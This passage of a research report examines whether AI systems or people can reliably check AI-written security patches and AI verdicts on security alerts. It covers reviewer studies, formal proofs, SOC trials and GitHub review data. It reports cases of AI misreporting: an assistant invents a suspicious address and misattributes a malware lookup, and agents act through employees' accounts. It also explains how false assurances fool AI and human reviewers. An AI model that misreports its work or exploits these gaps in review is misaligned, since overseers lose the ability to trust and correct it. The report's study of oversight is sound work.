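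The argument is strongest when the expert has to read all four patches. If automated attacks and tests filter out most of the bad ones first, the expert can focus on questions that only people close to the project can answer. For example, a restricted evaluator in Spring AI may reject some expressions that the old one accepted, and a maintainer would have to decide whether users need them.

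## Can one AI system verify another's fix?

An expert looking for the one good patch among four would save a lot of time if an AI system could reject the bad ones first. The simplest checker is a model that reads each patch and judges whether it works. It may notice problems no test covers, such as a second way to reach the same flaw, but its judgment is not guaranteed to be right.

A model that can run the software can write its own tests. If it finds an input that makes the patched program fail, anyone can rerun that input and see the failure. An approval is weaker evidence because it covers only the inputs the model tried. The tests themselves can also be wrong. If the model misinterprets what the program should do, it will write tests that check for the wrong output.

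Formal verification means proving mathematically that code has a stated property. An AI model can write the proof, and an ordinary program then checks every step. The proof can cover every possible input within stated limits, but it proves only the property that someone wrote down.

### AI reviewers on 90 patches

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested reviewers that could both read patches and run tests. In November 2026, they gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. Each model reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before answering. This produced 810 reviews. The models had the bug report and the code, but not the official fix or internet access.

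All 90 patches had passed the tests of a widely used benchmark, but 55 were wrong by stricter standards. Accepting one of the 55 is a false success, and rejecting one of the 35 correct patches is a false alarm.

| Model and effort | False successes (of 55) | False alarms (of 35) | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 37 (67%) | 2 (6%) | $0.044 |
| Opus, medium | 26 (47%) | 2 (6%) | $0.095 |
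| Opus, high | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) | $0.120 |
| Sonnet, low | 36 (65%) | 2 (6%) | $0.023 |
| Sonnet, medium | 33 (60%) | 3 (9%) | $0.027 |
| Sonnet, high | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) | $0.047 |
| Haiku, low | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) | $0.002 |
| Haiku, medium | 35 (64%) | 7 (20%) | $0.004 |
| Haiku, high | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) | $0.008 |

All three models caught more wrong patches at high effort than at low, although the evidence for Sonnet narrowly missed the study's threshold. Even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong patches. More effort is unlikely to eliminate these errors for Opus, which caught only one more wrong patch at high effort than at medium.

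These reviewers would still reduce the share of wrong patches that reach a maintainer. If about 17% of incoming patches are wrong, 9% of those that Opus accepts at high effort are wrong. If half the incoming patches are wrong, about a third of those it accepts are still wrong.

AI reviewers can also approve patches with almost no scrutiny. At low effort, Opus accepted 18 patches without taking any reasoning steps before answering, and six of them were wrong.

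Two of the three researchers have a stake in the subject. Shen develops Trust My Bot, a tool that has an AI review code before developers merge it, and Zhang is a member of the project. The main result is unfavorable to such tools, which makes it easier to believe. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models tested, computed the statistics and drafted the paper. The researchers corrected 11 of the labels after the reviews were finished. With the original labels, Opus did worse, accepting 55% of the wrong patches at high effort.

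The larger uncertainty is whether all 55 patches should count as wrong. Another Claude model compared the bug reports with the failing tests and found that, for 32 of the patches, the report may not require what the test checks. Opus at high effort accepted 17 of those 32, but only one of the six patches that clearly failed to do what the report asked. Without the 32 disputed patches, too few remain to show that high effort beats low effort for any model.

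In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewing model described the defect that the stricter test checks for. It may have accepted the patch because it judged, perhaps correctly, that the bug report didn't require fixing that case.

This leniency would be riskier for a security fix, because an attacker can use inputs that the bug report didn't mention. The study doesn't show how much riskier, because its patches fixed ordinary bugs and its reviewers were instructed to treat security remarks as feedback, not as grounds for rejection. Shen, Zhang and Wang cite an experiment by Trad and colleagues with security patches designed to mislead, in which an AI judge was right only 55.4% of the time on average.

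### Trusting another tool's word

Many companies give AI reviewers both the code and a report from a static analyser, a program that looks for flaws in code without running it. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested what happens when such a report is wrong.

The study used 916 pairs of C and C++ functions, each with a vulnerable version and a fixed one, and asked models to judge whether each function was safe. The code stayed the same while the accompanying notes changed. Some notes were true, while others gave a false assurance that a missing safety check was present or a false alarm that an existing check was missing. The study covered 11 model configurations from four vendors and 16,572 audits.

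False assurances lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. When told that a check was missing, the model searched for it and often found it, whereas an assurance gave it no reason to search. True notes raised accuracy by only about two points. The models thus showed something like automation bias, mainly towards reassuring notes.

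Telling the models to treat assurances as unproven claims seemed to work at first, then failed on new code. It worked better to check each note against the code in a separate request and show the reviewer which notes were false. On 300 new pairs, this raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. A second model's gain was half as large and could have been due to chance.

The finding probably matters for patches too, because a coding agent usually submits its patch with a summary that consists largely of assurances about what it fixed and which tests passed. Shen, Zhang and Wang withheld the writing agent's messages from their reviewers, so a reviewer that reads such messages might do worse than the table suggests. But Liu and Gao tested an analyser's notes on isolated functions, and a reviewer that can run the whole program has more ways to catch a false assurance.

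### When writer and checker make the same mistake

A second opinion is most useful when the second reviewer's mistakes have nothing to do with the first's. Suppose a model writes 100 patches, of which 30 are wrong, and tests on other models' patches suggest that the checker misses 30% of wrong ones. One would expect nine bad patches to get through. But suppose the writer went wrong because it misunderstood the bug report, and the checker, a similar model, misunderstands it in the same way 80% of the time. Then 24 get through. (These numbers are invented.)

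With Spring AI, for example, a checker that also attributed the vulnerability to dangerous characters in the input would confirm that the patch neutralises them and approve it, without examining whether the evaluator is too powerful.

The Django study's data can be used to test whether two checkers' errors are independent, though not whether a writer's and a checker's are. Opus at medium effort accepted 26 of the 55 wrong patches, and Haiku at high effort accepted 28, or 51%. If their errors were independent, Haiku would also accept about 51% of the 26 that Opus accepted.

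| How the two reviewers' errors relate | Wrong patches that both accept |
|---|---|
| Independent | 13 |
| As measured | 21 |
| Haiku accepts everything Opus accepts | 26 |

Adding Haiku as a second reviewer would therefore stop five of the 26 bad patches, compared with the 13 expected if the two models' errors were independent. The correlation between their verdicts on the wrong patches is about 0.57, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical verdicts. Some of the 21 bad patches that both models accepted may be defensible, since the tests may demand too much, but the two models would still be a poor substitute for two independent reviewers. Requiring both to approve would also cause more false alarms, affecting up to six of the 35 correct patches.

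Asking the same model again helps even less. Opus repeated 20 of its high-effort reviews and gave the same verdict every time.

AI systems may make the same mistakes partly because they remember the same fixes. For 38 of 67 issues, Opus could reproduce from the bug report alone every line of the official fix that the report didn't already contain. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong patches for issues whose fixes it fully remembered, compared with 31% for issues whose fixes it remembered only in part. A model that remembers a fix may be more likely to write or accept a wrong patch that resembles it. But the well-remembered issues may also have been harder to review.

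An AI reviewer from another company may make fewer of the same errors as the model that wrote the fix, though models from different companies are trained on much of the same public code. It also helps to add a check that fails for different reasons, such as a fuzzer, which doesn't use the bug report and so can't repeat a model's misreading of it.

Evidence about a patch may also come from inside the model that writes it. Anthropic's interpretability team studies models' internal activity and increasingly uses it to monitor them. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that this monitoring has become more urgent because models now solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. In December 2026, the team judged that these monitors are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A monitor might reveal that an agent is pursuing an undisclosed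 aim, but that is a different problem from a faulty fix, since a model can misdiagnose a vulnerability without any such aim.

### Why a proof can be trusted whoever wrote it

Formal verification avoids the problem of shared mistakes for one part of the work, because the program that checks a proof is not a language model. It tests whether each step follows from the ones before, and a persuasive explanation has no effect on it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects the invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is also small enough for experts to examine closely.

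Labour used to be the obstacle to formal verification. Verifying seL4, the kernel of a small operating system, took about 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with Theorem, a verification company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, and the proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). That is more text than anyone could review, but people don't need to review it because the checker verifies the proofs.

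Claude started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, each of which passes arbitrary data to one part of a library. Claude turned each test into a mathematical statement roughly like this: for every input up to a certain size, the program runs without a memory error. It then wrote a proof, which a proof checker called Rocq verified. When Claude found a bug that made the statement false, it could repair the code and prove the statement for the repaired version.

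A proof covers every possible input, while a fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of them, since there are more than 10^240 different inputs of just 100 bytes. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Russian-language news report, describes a bug in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory. A fuzzer would be unlikely to try such an input. The project also found a flaw in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files.

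The proofs are about the compiled program, the instructions that the processor carries out, so they cover whatever the compiler produced. A compiler can delete part of a patch, such as the late overflow check in the LLVM example, and a proof about the source code might miss the deletion unless it modelled the language's rules exactly.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The program runs on a RISC-V processor. Most laptops and servers use other types, for which a compiler would produce different instructions.
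- It does one thing at a time. Flaws that arise when two parts of a program run at once are outside the proof.
- The operating system behaves like the simplified model of Linux that the proof uses.
- The input stays within the size limit, and the program calls the library in the way the fuzz test does. RBC-Ukraine counts 239 entry points across the 123 libraries, and the proofs don't extend to functions that those tests never reach.

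Anthropic itself warns that verified software is not free of bugs, and lean-zip shows where the remaining ones may be. According to *who watches the watchers*, ten AI agents built lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, and proved it correct in Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs. A tester then ran lean-zip 105 million times with Claude's help and found no memory errors in the application's own code. The two bugs that turned up were outside what the proofs covered, according to *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026). One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that lean-zip needs to run.

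Other projects use the word "verified" more loosely. Keles (2026) complains in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean many different things by it. For instance, an AI may translate a program into Lean and prove something about the translation, but the proof is little evidence about the original if the translation is inaccurate. Formalising software can still be useful. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), whose firm sells verification services, describe in *The proof is in the spec* how the head of Claude Code had a model formalise some of Anthropic's software and got 16 pull requests fixing real bugs. They argue that such a run finds bugs well but doesn't yet establish that the code is correct.

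### Choosing what to prove

A proof of memory safety doesn't show that a program still works, since a program that rejects every input never has a memory error. Buttercup's patch for nDPI, which stopped an overflow by deleting a feature, would pass a check that required only this proof. The PHP patch that rejected legitimate calls to `range()` probably would too. In the mruby case, a proof attempt could expose the remaining paths to a crash, but not the cases where the program silently gave wrong answers.

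An obvious remedy is to also prove that the patched program behaves exactly like the old one on every input that didn't crash the old one. This would rule out Buttercup's deletion if the deleted feature worked on any of those inputs. A person would still have to decide what PHP should do with `range(9.9, '0')`, because that call apparently crashed the old version, so the proof wouldn't cover it.

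Memory safety is the easy case because almost every program needs it and its definition barely changes between programs. Rules about who may do what are specific to each product. In LiteLLM, the important property was that only certain users could make the server start a program, and that it could start only certain programs. A checker that relied on a general definition of memory errors would not test for that property, because the definition doesn't include it.

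Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes the company's proof that any transaction a blockchain network accepts can pay at least its processing fee when it runs. The design lets some accounts spend money they would normally have to keep in reserve under certain conditions, so the company needed to know which exceptions it wanted before it could state the property. Proving the property for a model of the system took four person-weeks by hand in July 2025. The company would not be surprised if AI agents could now do more than 95% of that work.

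In an experiment by Anthropic, an AI model found more bugs when it was told which rule the code broke. The company tested its models on 21 known logic bugs, in which software breaks a rule it should follow, often without crashing. Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of them by reviewing the source code alone and 20 when it was also told the rule, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026). When the model instead wrote an informal argument that the code was correct, it found eight without the rule and all 21 with it.

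The researchers already knew which rule each bug broke, but a maintainer would have to list all the important rules in advance. Metz makes a similar point about verification in general in *Cyber Defence*, arguing that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use an application.

Models are getting better at working out the rules for themselves. In the same test without hints, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug and the much newer Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Part of the improvement comes from memory, because recent models recalled most of the older bugs. But of the nine bugs that no model recalled, Sonnet 4.5 found none and Mythos 5.2 found five.

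Models can also write formal specifications, the precise statements that a proof must establish. In *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) judged that Claude had written arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of a benchmark's problems, although the benchmark's own scoring accepted only 81.3%. Benchmark problems come with a description of what the program should do. Much real software has no such description, and code that contains a flaw is a poor guide to what it was supposed to do.

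A second model could compare the specification with the documentation, but it might repeat the first model's misunderstanding. The proof checker would not catch this mistake, because it can confirm that a program obeys a rule but not that the rule is the one users need.

People can at least review a rule much faster than a proof. Language models wrote most of the proofs in *libshrincs* (2026), a library for a digital signature scheme proposed for Bitcoin. Human reviewers can then focus on whether the definitions describe the intended scheme, whether the assumptions are reasonable, and whether the theorem guarantees enough security to be useful. The library's developer wrote a tutorial so that people who have never used the proof software can do this review.

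## What happens when analysts oversee AI that sorts security alerts?

Researchers have measured human oversight of security AI most directly in security operations centers (SOCs), where analysts decide whether alerts show real attacks. Analysts can usually judge an alert with a quick yes or no, and experts can agree on the right answer in advance. Experimenters can therefore include a wrong AI verdict and count how many analysts notice. This is much harder with patches, which take longer to judge and leave more room for disagreement about what is correct.

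### A trial with planted errors

Microsoft sells an AI agent that sorts emails employees have reported as suspicious. A large company can receive hundreds or thousands of these reports a week, and most of the emails are harmless. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes a test of the agent in which 167 professional security analysts from outside Microsoft were each asked to classify 25 emails as malicious or not. The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of which were malicious.

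Bono, who works at Microsoft, divided the analysts at random into three groups:

- 52 analysts worked unaided, with the emails in random order.
- 56 analysts saw the agent's verdict on each email and could read a short explanation. The emails that the agent had flagged came first. Bono told this group that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.
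- 59 analysts also got the flagged emails first, but nobody told them that an AI had sorted the queue.

The agent had judged all 93 emails correctly, so Bono gave the analysts mistakes to catch by reversing some verdicts and attaching plausible explanations. For instance, a phishing email that posed as a Microsoft 365 notice got the explanation the agent had written for a genuine notice. Of each analyst's 25 emails, 23 had correct verdicts, one was malicious but shown as cleared by the agent, and one was harmless but shown as flagged. Pay depended on speed and accuracy, and spotting a malicious email earned four times as many points as recognising a harmless one.

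Analysts who used the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as unaided analysts. This figure assumes that nobody reads the emails the agent clears, because the product closes those automatically. It also uses the original sample, in which the agent made no mistakes. If the agent is wrong as often as it was in the experiment and 20% of the emails are malicious, the figure falls to 3.1 times. In both cases, 83% of the gain came from skipping the cleared emails, and the rest came from the agent's verdicts and explanations.

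In the experiment, the analysts had to classify every email, including those the agent had cleared, so the results measure how well they caught the agent's mistakes.

| Email and agent's verdict | Wrong answers from analysts who saw the verdict | Wrong answers from unaided analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly flagged | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless, correctly cleared | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged | 54% | 48% |
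| Malicious, wrongly cleared | 46% | 17% |

Analysts who saw the agent's verdict missed 46% of the malicious emails that it had wrongly cleared, while unaided analysts missed 17% of them. The agent's false alarms had no clear effect. Analysts who saw them accepted slightly more than half, but unaided analysts judged nearly half of the same emails malicious. The AI models that Liu and Gao tested were also misled mainly by false assurances.

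Bono concludes that analysts do not rubber-stamp the agent's "malicious" verdicts. They also spent more time on malicious emails when they had the agent, about 2.8 minutes each compared with 1.9. (The paper labels these times as seconds, but they fit its totals only as minutes.)

Since each analyst saw only one planted error of each kind, the percentages are imprecise. By a rough calculation, the true increase in missed emails could be anywhere from 12 to 46 percentage points. The true change in acceptance of false alarms could be anywhere from a 13-point decrease to a 25-point increase. The trial is therefore good evidence that a wrong "not malicious" verdict misleads people, but weaker evidence that they resist false alarms.

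### What happens to 100 wrongly cleared emails

Bono recommends leaving the cleared emails unread, arguing that analysts usually agree with the agent about them, so a second look takes time and adds little protection.

To test this with the trial's numbers, suppose the agent wrongly clears 100 malicious emails. If 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts are correct, as Bono told the analysts, those 100 are among 2,000 cleared emails. The table applies the trial's error rates and reading times to all 2,000.

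| Who looks at the cleared emails | Malicious emails caught | Malicious emails missed | Harmless emails wrongly flagged | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided analysts | 83 | 17 | 665 | About 80 hours |
| Analysts who see the verdict | 54 | 46 | 266 | About 60 hours |
| Nobody | 0 | 100 | 0 | None |

Analysts catch 29 fewer malicious emails when they see the agent's verdict, but they still catch 54, more than half of those the agent missed. Without the review, those 54 would get through as well, so the high miss rate is a poor reason to cancel it.

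The time required is a better reason. Analysts who see the verdict need 60 hours to catch 54 malicious emails, or a little over an hour for each, and someone then has to deal with 266 false alarms. Malicious emails were rarer in Microsoft's original sample than in the experiment. At that rate, fewer than 3% of the cleared emails would be malicious, and each catch would take about two hours. That is time well spent if the email would have given an attacker an administrator's password, but not if another defence would have blocked the link anyway.

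Bono also reports that leaving the cleared emails unread does not reduce protection. At the agent's error rate in the experiment, analysts found 70% of all malicious emails this way, compared with 79% for unaided analysts. The difference was not statistically significant after an adjustment for experience, but a trial of this size could easily miss a real loss. If analysts had also read the cleared emails while seeing the agent's verdicts, they would have found about 81%.

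It was still reasonable for analysts to trust the agent. For every malicious email it wrongly cleared, it correctly cleared 19 harmless ones, and its verdicts made analysts much better at recognising those harmless emails. Under the trial's scoring, analysts who saw the verdicts did better on the cleared emails overall. They would have done worse only if missing one malicious email counted as more than about 14 false alarms. A company might give a missed email more weight than that, because a false alarm usually takes minutes to resolve and a successful phishing attack can lead to a break-in.

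The planted errors may also make human review look better than it is. The real agent had recognised all of these malicious emails, so they were presumably not the most deceptive kind. Emails that do fool the agent may also fool people more often, in which case both groups would catch fewer than the table shows.

Microsoft stands to gain from a result that favours its product and the way the product already works. The 46% miss rate is easier to believe because it is less favourable to the company.

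### A university team and its AI assistant

Microsoft's analysts worked through a single batch of emails with a tool they had never used before. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Al Faisal and colleagues, 2026) covers 14 months of everyday work in a large university's SOC. Two doctoral students on the research team joined the SOC as analysts and built an AI assistant to fit how their colleagues worked. When an analyst gives it a ticket (the record of an alert), the assistant searches the university's logs, looks up internet addresses in outside threat databases, identifies the device and its owner, and drafts a report. It can't change anything on the network. An analyst decides what the alert means, files the final report and is responsible for the decision.

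Between late April and the end of July 2026, six experienced analysts used the assistant on 108 tickets. The researchers compared each of its drafts with the report the analyst filed.

| Part of the AI's draft | Tickets where the analyst kept it |
|---|---|
| Some or all of the text | 98 (91%) |
| The recommended action | 74 (69%) |
| The verdict (harmless, uncertain or malicious) | 72 (67%) |

Analysts often kept the AI's research but made their own decision. The AI labeled 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 came from the same warning about a Cloudflare tunnel, which makes a program on a private computer reachable from the internet. The AI classed each tunnel as unusual, but the analysts knew that students at the university often set them up. This information wasn't in any database the AI could search.

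Other SOCs report the same problem. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026), a manager says that a language model kept flagging the company's nightly backups as data theft. Large encrypted transfers at night look like theft to anyone who doesn't know the backup schedule.

University analysts were reluctant to use the assistant at first, and used it on only three tickets in the first four weeks. It presented its search results as text, and one analyst insisted on repeating the searches by hand, which cancelled any time saved. The researchers then changed the software so that it opened the web page behind each search and attached a screenshot to the draft. In the last four weeks of the study, the analysts used the assistant on almost half of the SOC's tickets. Growing familiarity and a new report layout may also have contributed to the increase.

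The screenshots helped because a language model can write that a database lists an address as dangerous without having looked it up. This model could produce only text, so it couldn't have faked a screenshot. Analysts already attached similar screenshots to their own reports and could check one at a glance.

A screenshot is evidence that a search result is genuine, but the AI can still misunderstand what the result means. One alert about a Windows computer included a link to a malware sample as background information. The AI looked up the sample in a virus database and reported it as though it were on the computer. The analyst closed the alert as harmless. A screenshot of that search would still have been genuine. In another case, the AI made up a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in its search results. An analyst discovered this by asking where the address had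 come from.

When analysts changed a verdict, they nearly always made it less serious. In all seven outright disagreements, the AI called the alert malicious and the analyst closed it as harmless. Analysts raised only two verdicts, both from uncertain to malicious. The published counts also imply that they accepted all 38 of the AI's "harmless" verdicts. Those verdicts may all have been right, since most alerts are harmless. But verdicts of this kind misled analysts in Microsoft's trial, and the university study included no planted errors to test whether analysts would notice a wrong one.

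The 91% reuse rate is also weak evidence of accuracy, because analysts read the AI's draft before making up their minds, so their agreement was not an independent check. They chose which tickets to give it, and nobody investigated the tickets again from scratch. If an analyst copied a mistaken draft word for word, the study would count that as complete reuse.

How much of the AI's draft analysts reuse also seems to depend on its layout. Banstola and colleagues scored how closely each final report matched the AI's draft. The median was about 70% with the assistant's original instructions and 94% with revised instructions that changed only the report's layout. Even a report that an analyst wrote from scratch scored around 50%, because it described the same incident and mentioned the same addresses.

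The three analysts who used the assistant most thought it saved them 30 to 50% of their time on each ticket. The recorded times are consistent with this for two of them, but the comparison depends on their own estimates of how long the work took by hand.

Banstola and colleagues think their results ease the worry that analysts will trust AI too much. The analysts questioned the drafts and caught some mistakes. But their managers had selected them for their experience, and they used an unofficial tool at their own risk, which gave them reasons to be careful. The researchers acknowledge that official approval could change how careful analysts are. One analyst said "I don't work tickets without the Companion" by the end of the study, even though the tool was still unofficial.

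### Leaving the decision to people

Analysts can also use AI without asking it for a verdict. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) examined 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire asked OpenAI's GPT-4 over ten months in 2023 and 2024. About 31% of the questions were about computer commands, and analysts typically pasted one in and asked what it did. Another 22% were requests to write or improve text, such as an incident description, and 11% were about code. The researchers conclude that analysts used the AI to make sense of evidence and kept the important decisions for themselves.

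The analysts had little choice, because GPT-4 had no access to the internet or to eSentire's systems, and company rules barred them from giving it confidential data. It therefore could not investigate an alert as the university's assistant did. Its answers could still influence a decision. For example, an analyst might well close an alert if GPT-4 described a malicious command as routine maintenance. GPT-4 also often went beyond the question, pointing out suspicious behaviour or recommending next steps. Singh and colleagues did not assess whether the answers were correct, so the study shows what analysts wanted from AI but not whether it improved their decisions.

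Analysts elsewhere seem to both use and distrust these tools. Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 892 posts from security forums on Reddit. According to Banstola and colleagues, this and similar research found substantial use of language models, along with concerns about their reliability and the work of verifying their output.

In another experiment, Kramer and colleagues used 50 real security incidents and 18 analysts to compare incident summaries written by AI alone with those written by analysts with AI help. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI-only summaries frequently left out critical details or contained factual errors. When analysts worked with the AI, they spent less effort, and the summaries became more consistent and easier to read. This is a good reason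 to keep an analyst involved, although a clear, consistent summary can still omit something important.

How confident the AI sounds also affects whether people accept its answers. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), Tariq, Singh and colleagues asked 58 volunteers, none of them professional analysts, to identify phishing emails or signs of an intrusion in network data. With help from a language model, the volunteers raised fewer false alarms about emails and missed fewer intrusions. But they were more likely to accept an answer that the model gave confidently, whether or not it was right.

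This study's evidence is limited because each person judged only three emails or two samples of network data with the AI's help. The models, Llama 2 and GPT-4, are also several generations old. In the intrusion task, everyone worked alone first, so practice may account for part of the improvement. The researchers had told the AI to treat every network event as potentially malicious, which may partly explain why people missed fewer intrusions. Still, Microsoft's trial suggests that professionals are also vulnerable to a wrong answer that comes with a plausible explanation.

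Asking the AI to explain itself is not a reliable protection. One engineer told Thurner and colleagues that a model can give sound-looking reasons for a wrong conclusion. Hahn and colleagues cite a field test by Nyre-Yu and colleagues in which a SOC installed a tool that explained an AI system's outputs. Analysts made little use of it, and their accuracy did not improve.

### Tired analysts and rare attacks

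Unaided analysts in a busy SOC may be less careful than the unaided analysts in Microsoft's trial, who classified 25 emails in about an hour and could earn more by doing it well. Analysts in a SOC may face mostly false alarms for an entire shift, and many develop alert fatigue, in which the volume of alerts wears down their attention. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 publications on AI and alert fatigue. It describes analysts who cope by suppressing whole categories of alerts, skimming for the ones marked severe, or relying too heavily on their tools' severity scores.

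Relying on a severity score is a form of automation bias that was common before language models. If fatigue raised analysts' unaided miss rate well above 17%, AI triage would compare more favourably with the human work it replaces. But fatigue could also make analysts more willing to accept the AI's mistakes. Microsoft's trial didn't test people at the end of a long shift, so it can't show how fatigue affects triage.

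Real attacks are also much rarer among ordinary alerts than among reported emails. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one SOC where about one in 10,000 daily alerts was linked to a real attack. At that rate, an AI filter that caught 99% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless alerts would still produce about 100 false alarms for every attack it found. An analyst who dismissed everything the filter flagged would be right 99% of the time.

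At that rate, Bono's argument about cost becomes much stronger. If an AI wrongly cleared one attack in five, as the agent did in the experiment, roughly 50,000 alerts would contain one missed attack. At two minutes per alert, an analyst would have to read for nearly 1,700 hours, or most of a working year, to reach it. A company might reasonably have people reread cleared emails that employees had reported, but it could not do the same for every cleared alert from its monitoring software.

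People who work in SOCs are aware of the danger. Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 of them, from 17 organisations, between January 2025 and April 2026. Asked to rate five risks of using language models, they rated over-reliance highest, above invented information. One security chief said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." Practitioners used to worry mainly about time wasted on false alarms, but now they worry that an analyst will accept an AI's mistake and let a real attack through.

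The interviewees mostly blamed human habits for this. One manager expected analysts to start trusting a model once it had worked for them in everyday life. They would skip one review because that was easier, then another, until the AI was making decisions without anyone having chosen to let it. Others mentioned time pressure, exhaustion and a weaker sense of personal responsibility when an AI shares the decision. One analyst feared that people would forget how to investigate alerts themselves, as many have forgotten how to read a paper map.

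These are opinions, and the researchers themselves had put over-reliance on the list of risks. Some fit the experimental evidence. For example, most interviewees wanted AI to err on the side of raising an alarm and leave the final check to a person. That makes sense if people examine alarms more carefully than assurances that nothing is wrong, as they seemed to in Microsoft's trial. But it would also give tired analysts more false alarms to read, and analysts in that trial accepted about half of the false alarms with or without the AI.

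Other beliefs are less certain. Some interviewees thought that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors. That would be a problem because many consider AI most useful to junior staff. In Microsoft's trial, the least experienced analysts found 8 to 9 percentage points more of the malicious emails. Bono suggests this may be because junior analysts do more of this work in their daily jobs. Recent practice at a task may matter more than years in the profession, but the result covers all malicious emails, not just the planted errors.

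Few studies have tested any of this in working SOCs. Ndichu and colleagues classify only a small number of the 87 core studies in their review as evidence from real operations, and some of that evidence comes from companies testing their own products. An earlier Microsoft trial found that 149 novices worked about 26% faster and 7% more accurately with the company's AI assistant. Ndichu and colleagues give this result less weight than independent, peer-reviewed work.

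Companies are adopting AI tools faster than they are adding safeguards. Many of the people Thurner and colleagues interviewed described strong competitive pressure to use AI despite their doubts, and one large company already lets it handle some alerts about logins from places too far apart for one person to have travelled between them in time. Nearly all the interviewees suggested connecting models to an organisation's own records to reduce errors, but only one reported doing so. Most said a person should check the AI's output before it takes effect, but a few admitted they don't always check it themselves.

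## What happens when people review fixes written by AI?

Patches take longer to judge than alerts, so reviewers may be more tempted to skim or skip them. Most of what researchers know about how people handle AI-written patches comes from one dataset, *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026). It contains pull requests that five coding agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) opened on GitHub by August 1, 2025. Researchers mostly use a subset of 33,596 pull requests from projects with about 100 or more stars. The agents have improved a great deal since then, so these studies are more informative about reviewers than about the quality of today's patches.

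### Does anyone review them?

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found no recorded review of any kind for 61.4% of the 33,596 pull requests. AI tools were the only reviewers of another 22.7%, so about 84% had no recorded human review. Other researchers, including Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, mistakenly cite 61.4% as the share without human review.

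The last two columns of the table cover only projects where the researchers had pull requests from both agents and people.

| Who commented | Agents' pull requests, all projects | Agents' pull requests, shared projects | People's pull requests, shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People and AI | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| People only | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |

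A "record" here means a comment, and Duma and colleagues seem to have counted only general discussion comments. Their total of 39,122 exactly matches the number of those comments in AIDev, which separately stores 28,875 review verdicts (such as "approve") and 19,450 comments on particular lines of code. This count would miss a maintainer who read a patch closely and clicked "approve", but would include one who wrote "thanks" without reading it. The 61.4% also includes pull requests that maintainers rejected or had not yet decided on, so it doesn't measure how much merged code went unchecked.

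In the shared projects, people commented on about 30% of agents' pull requests and 31% of other people's, so light review is evidently normal on GitHub, whoever wrote the code. But about a quarter of their comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% of those on other people's work.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports a wider gap, with 50.2% of agents' pull requests receiving no review comments, compared with 37.9% of people's. It also raises a problem with counting reviewers. When a developer asks an agent for a fix, reads the result and merges it, the developer is an independent reviewer if the agent counts as the author, but is approving their own work if the agent is just a tool. Independent review has become more common by the first definition and has sharply declined by the second.

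An approval recorded under an employee's name may not have come from that employee. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examines a financial technology startup where AI agents acted through employees' accounts, which makes it harder to tell from the log whether a person or an agent took an action.

### Security changes

In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues searched the 33,596 pull requests for words such as "vulnerability", "injection" and "crash", then used a Google model to discard the irrelevant ones, which left 675. Maintainers had merged 52.4% of these and closed 32.4% without merging, and the rest were still open.

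*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identifies 1,293 security-related pull requests in the same data, based on search results checked by hand. Many did not repair a known vulnerability. Agents most often did supporting work, such as adding tests, improving error handling or changing settings. The acceptance rate for security-related changes is therefore only a loose guide to how maintainers treat security fixes.

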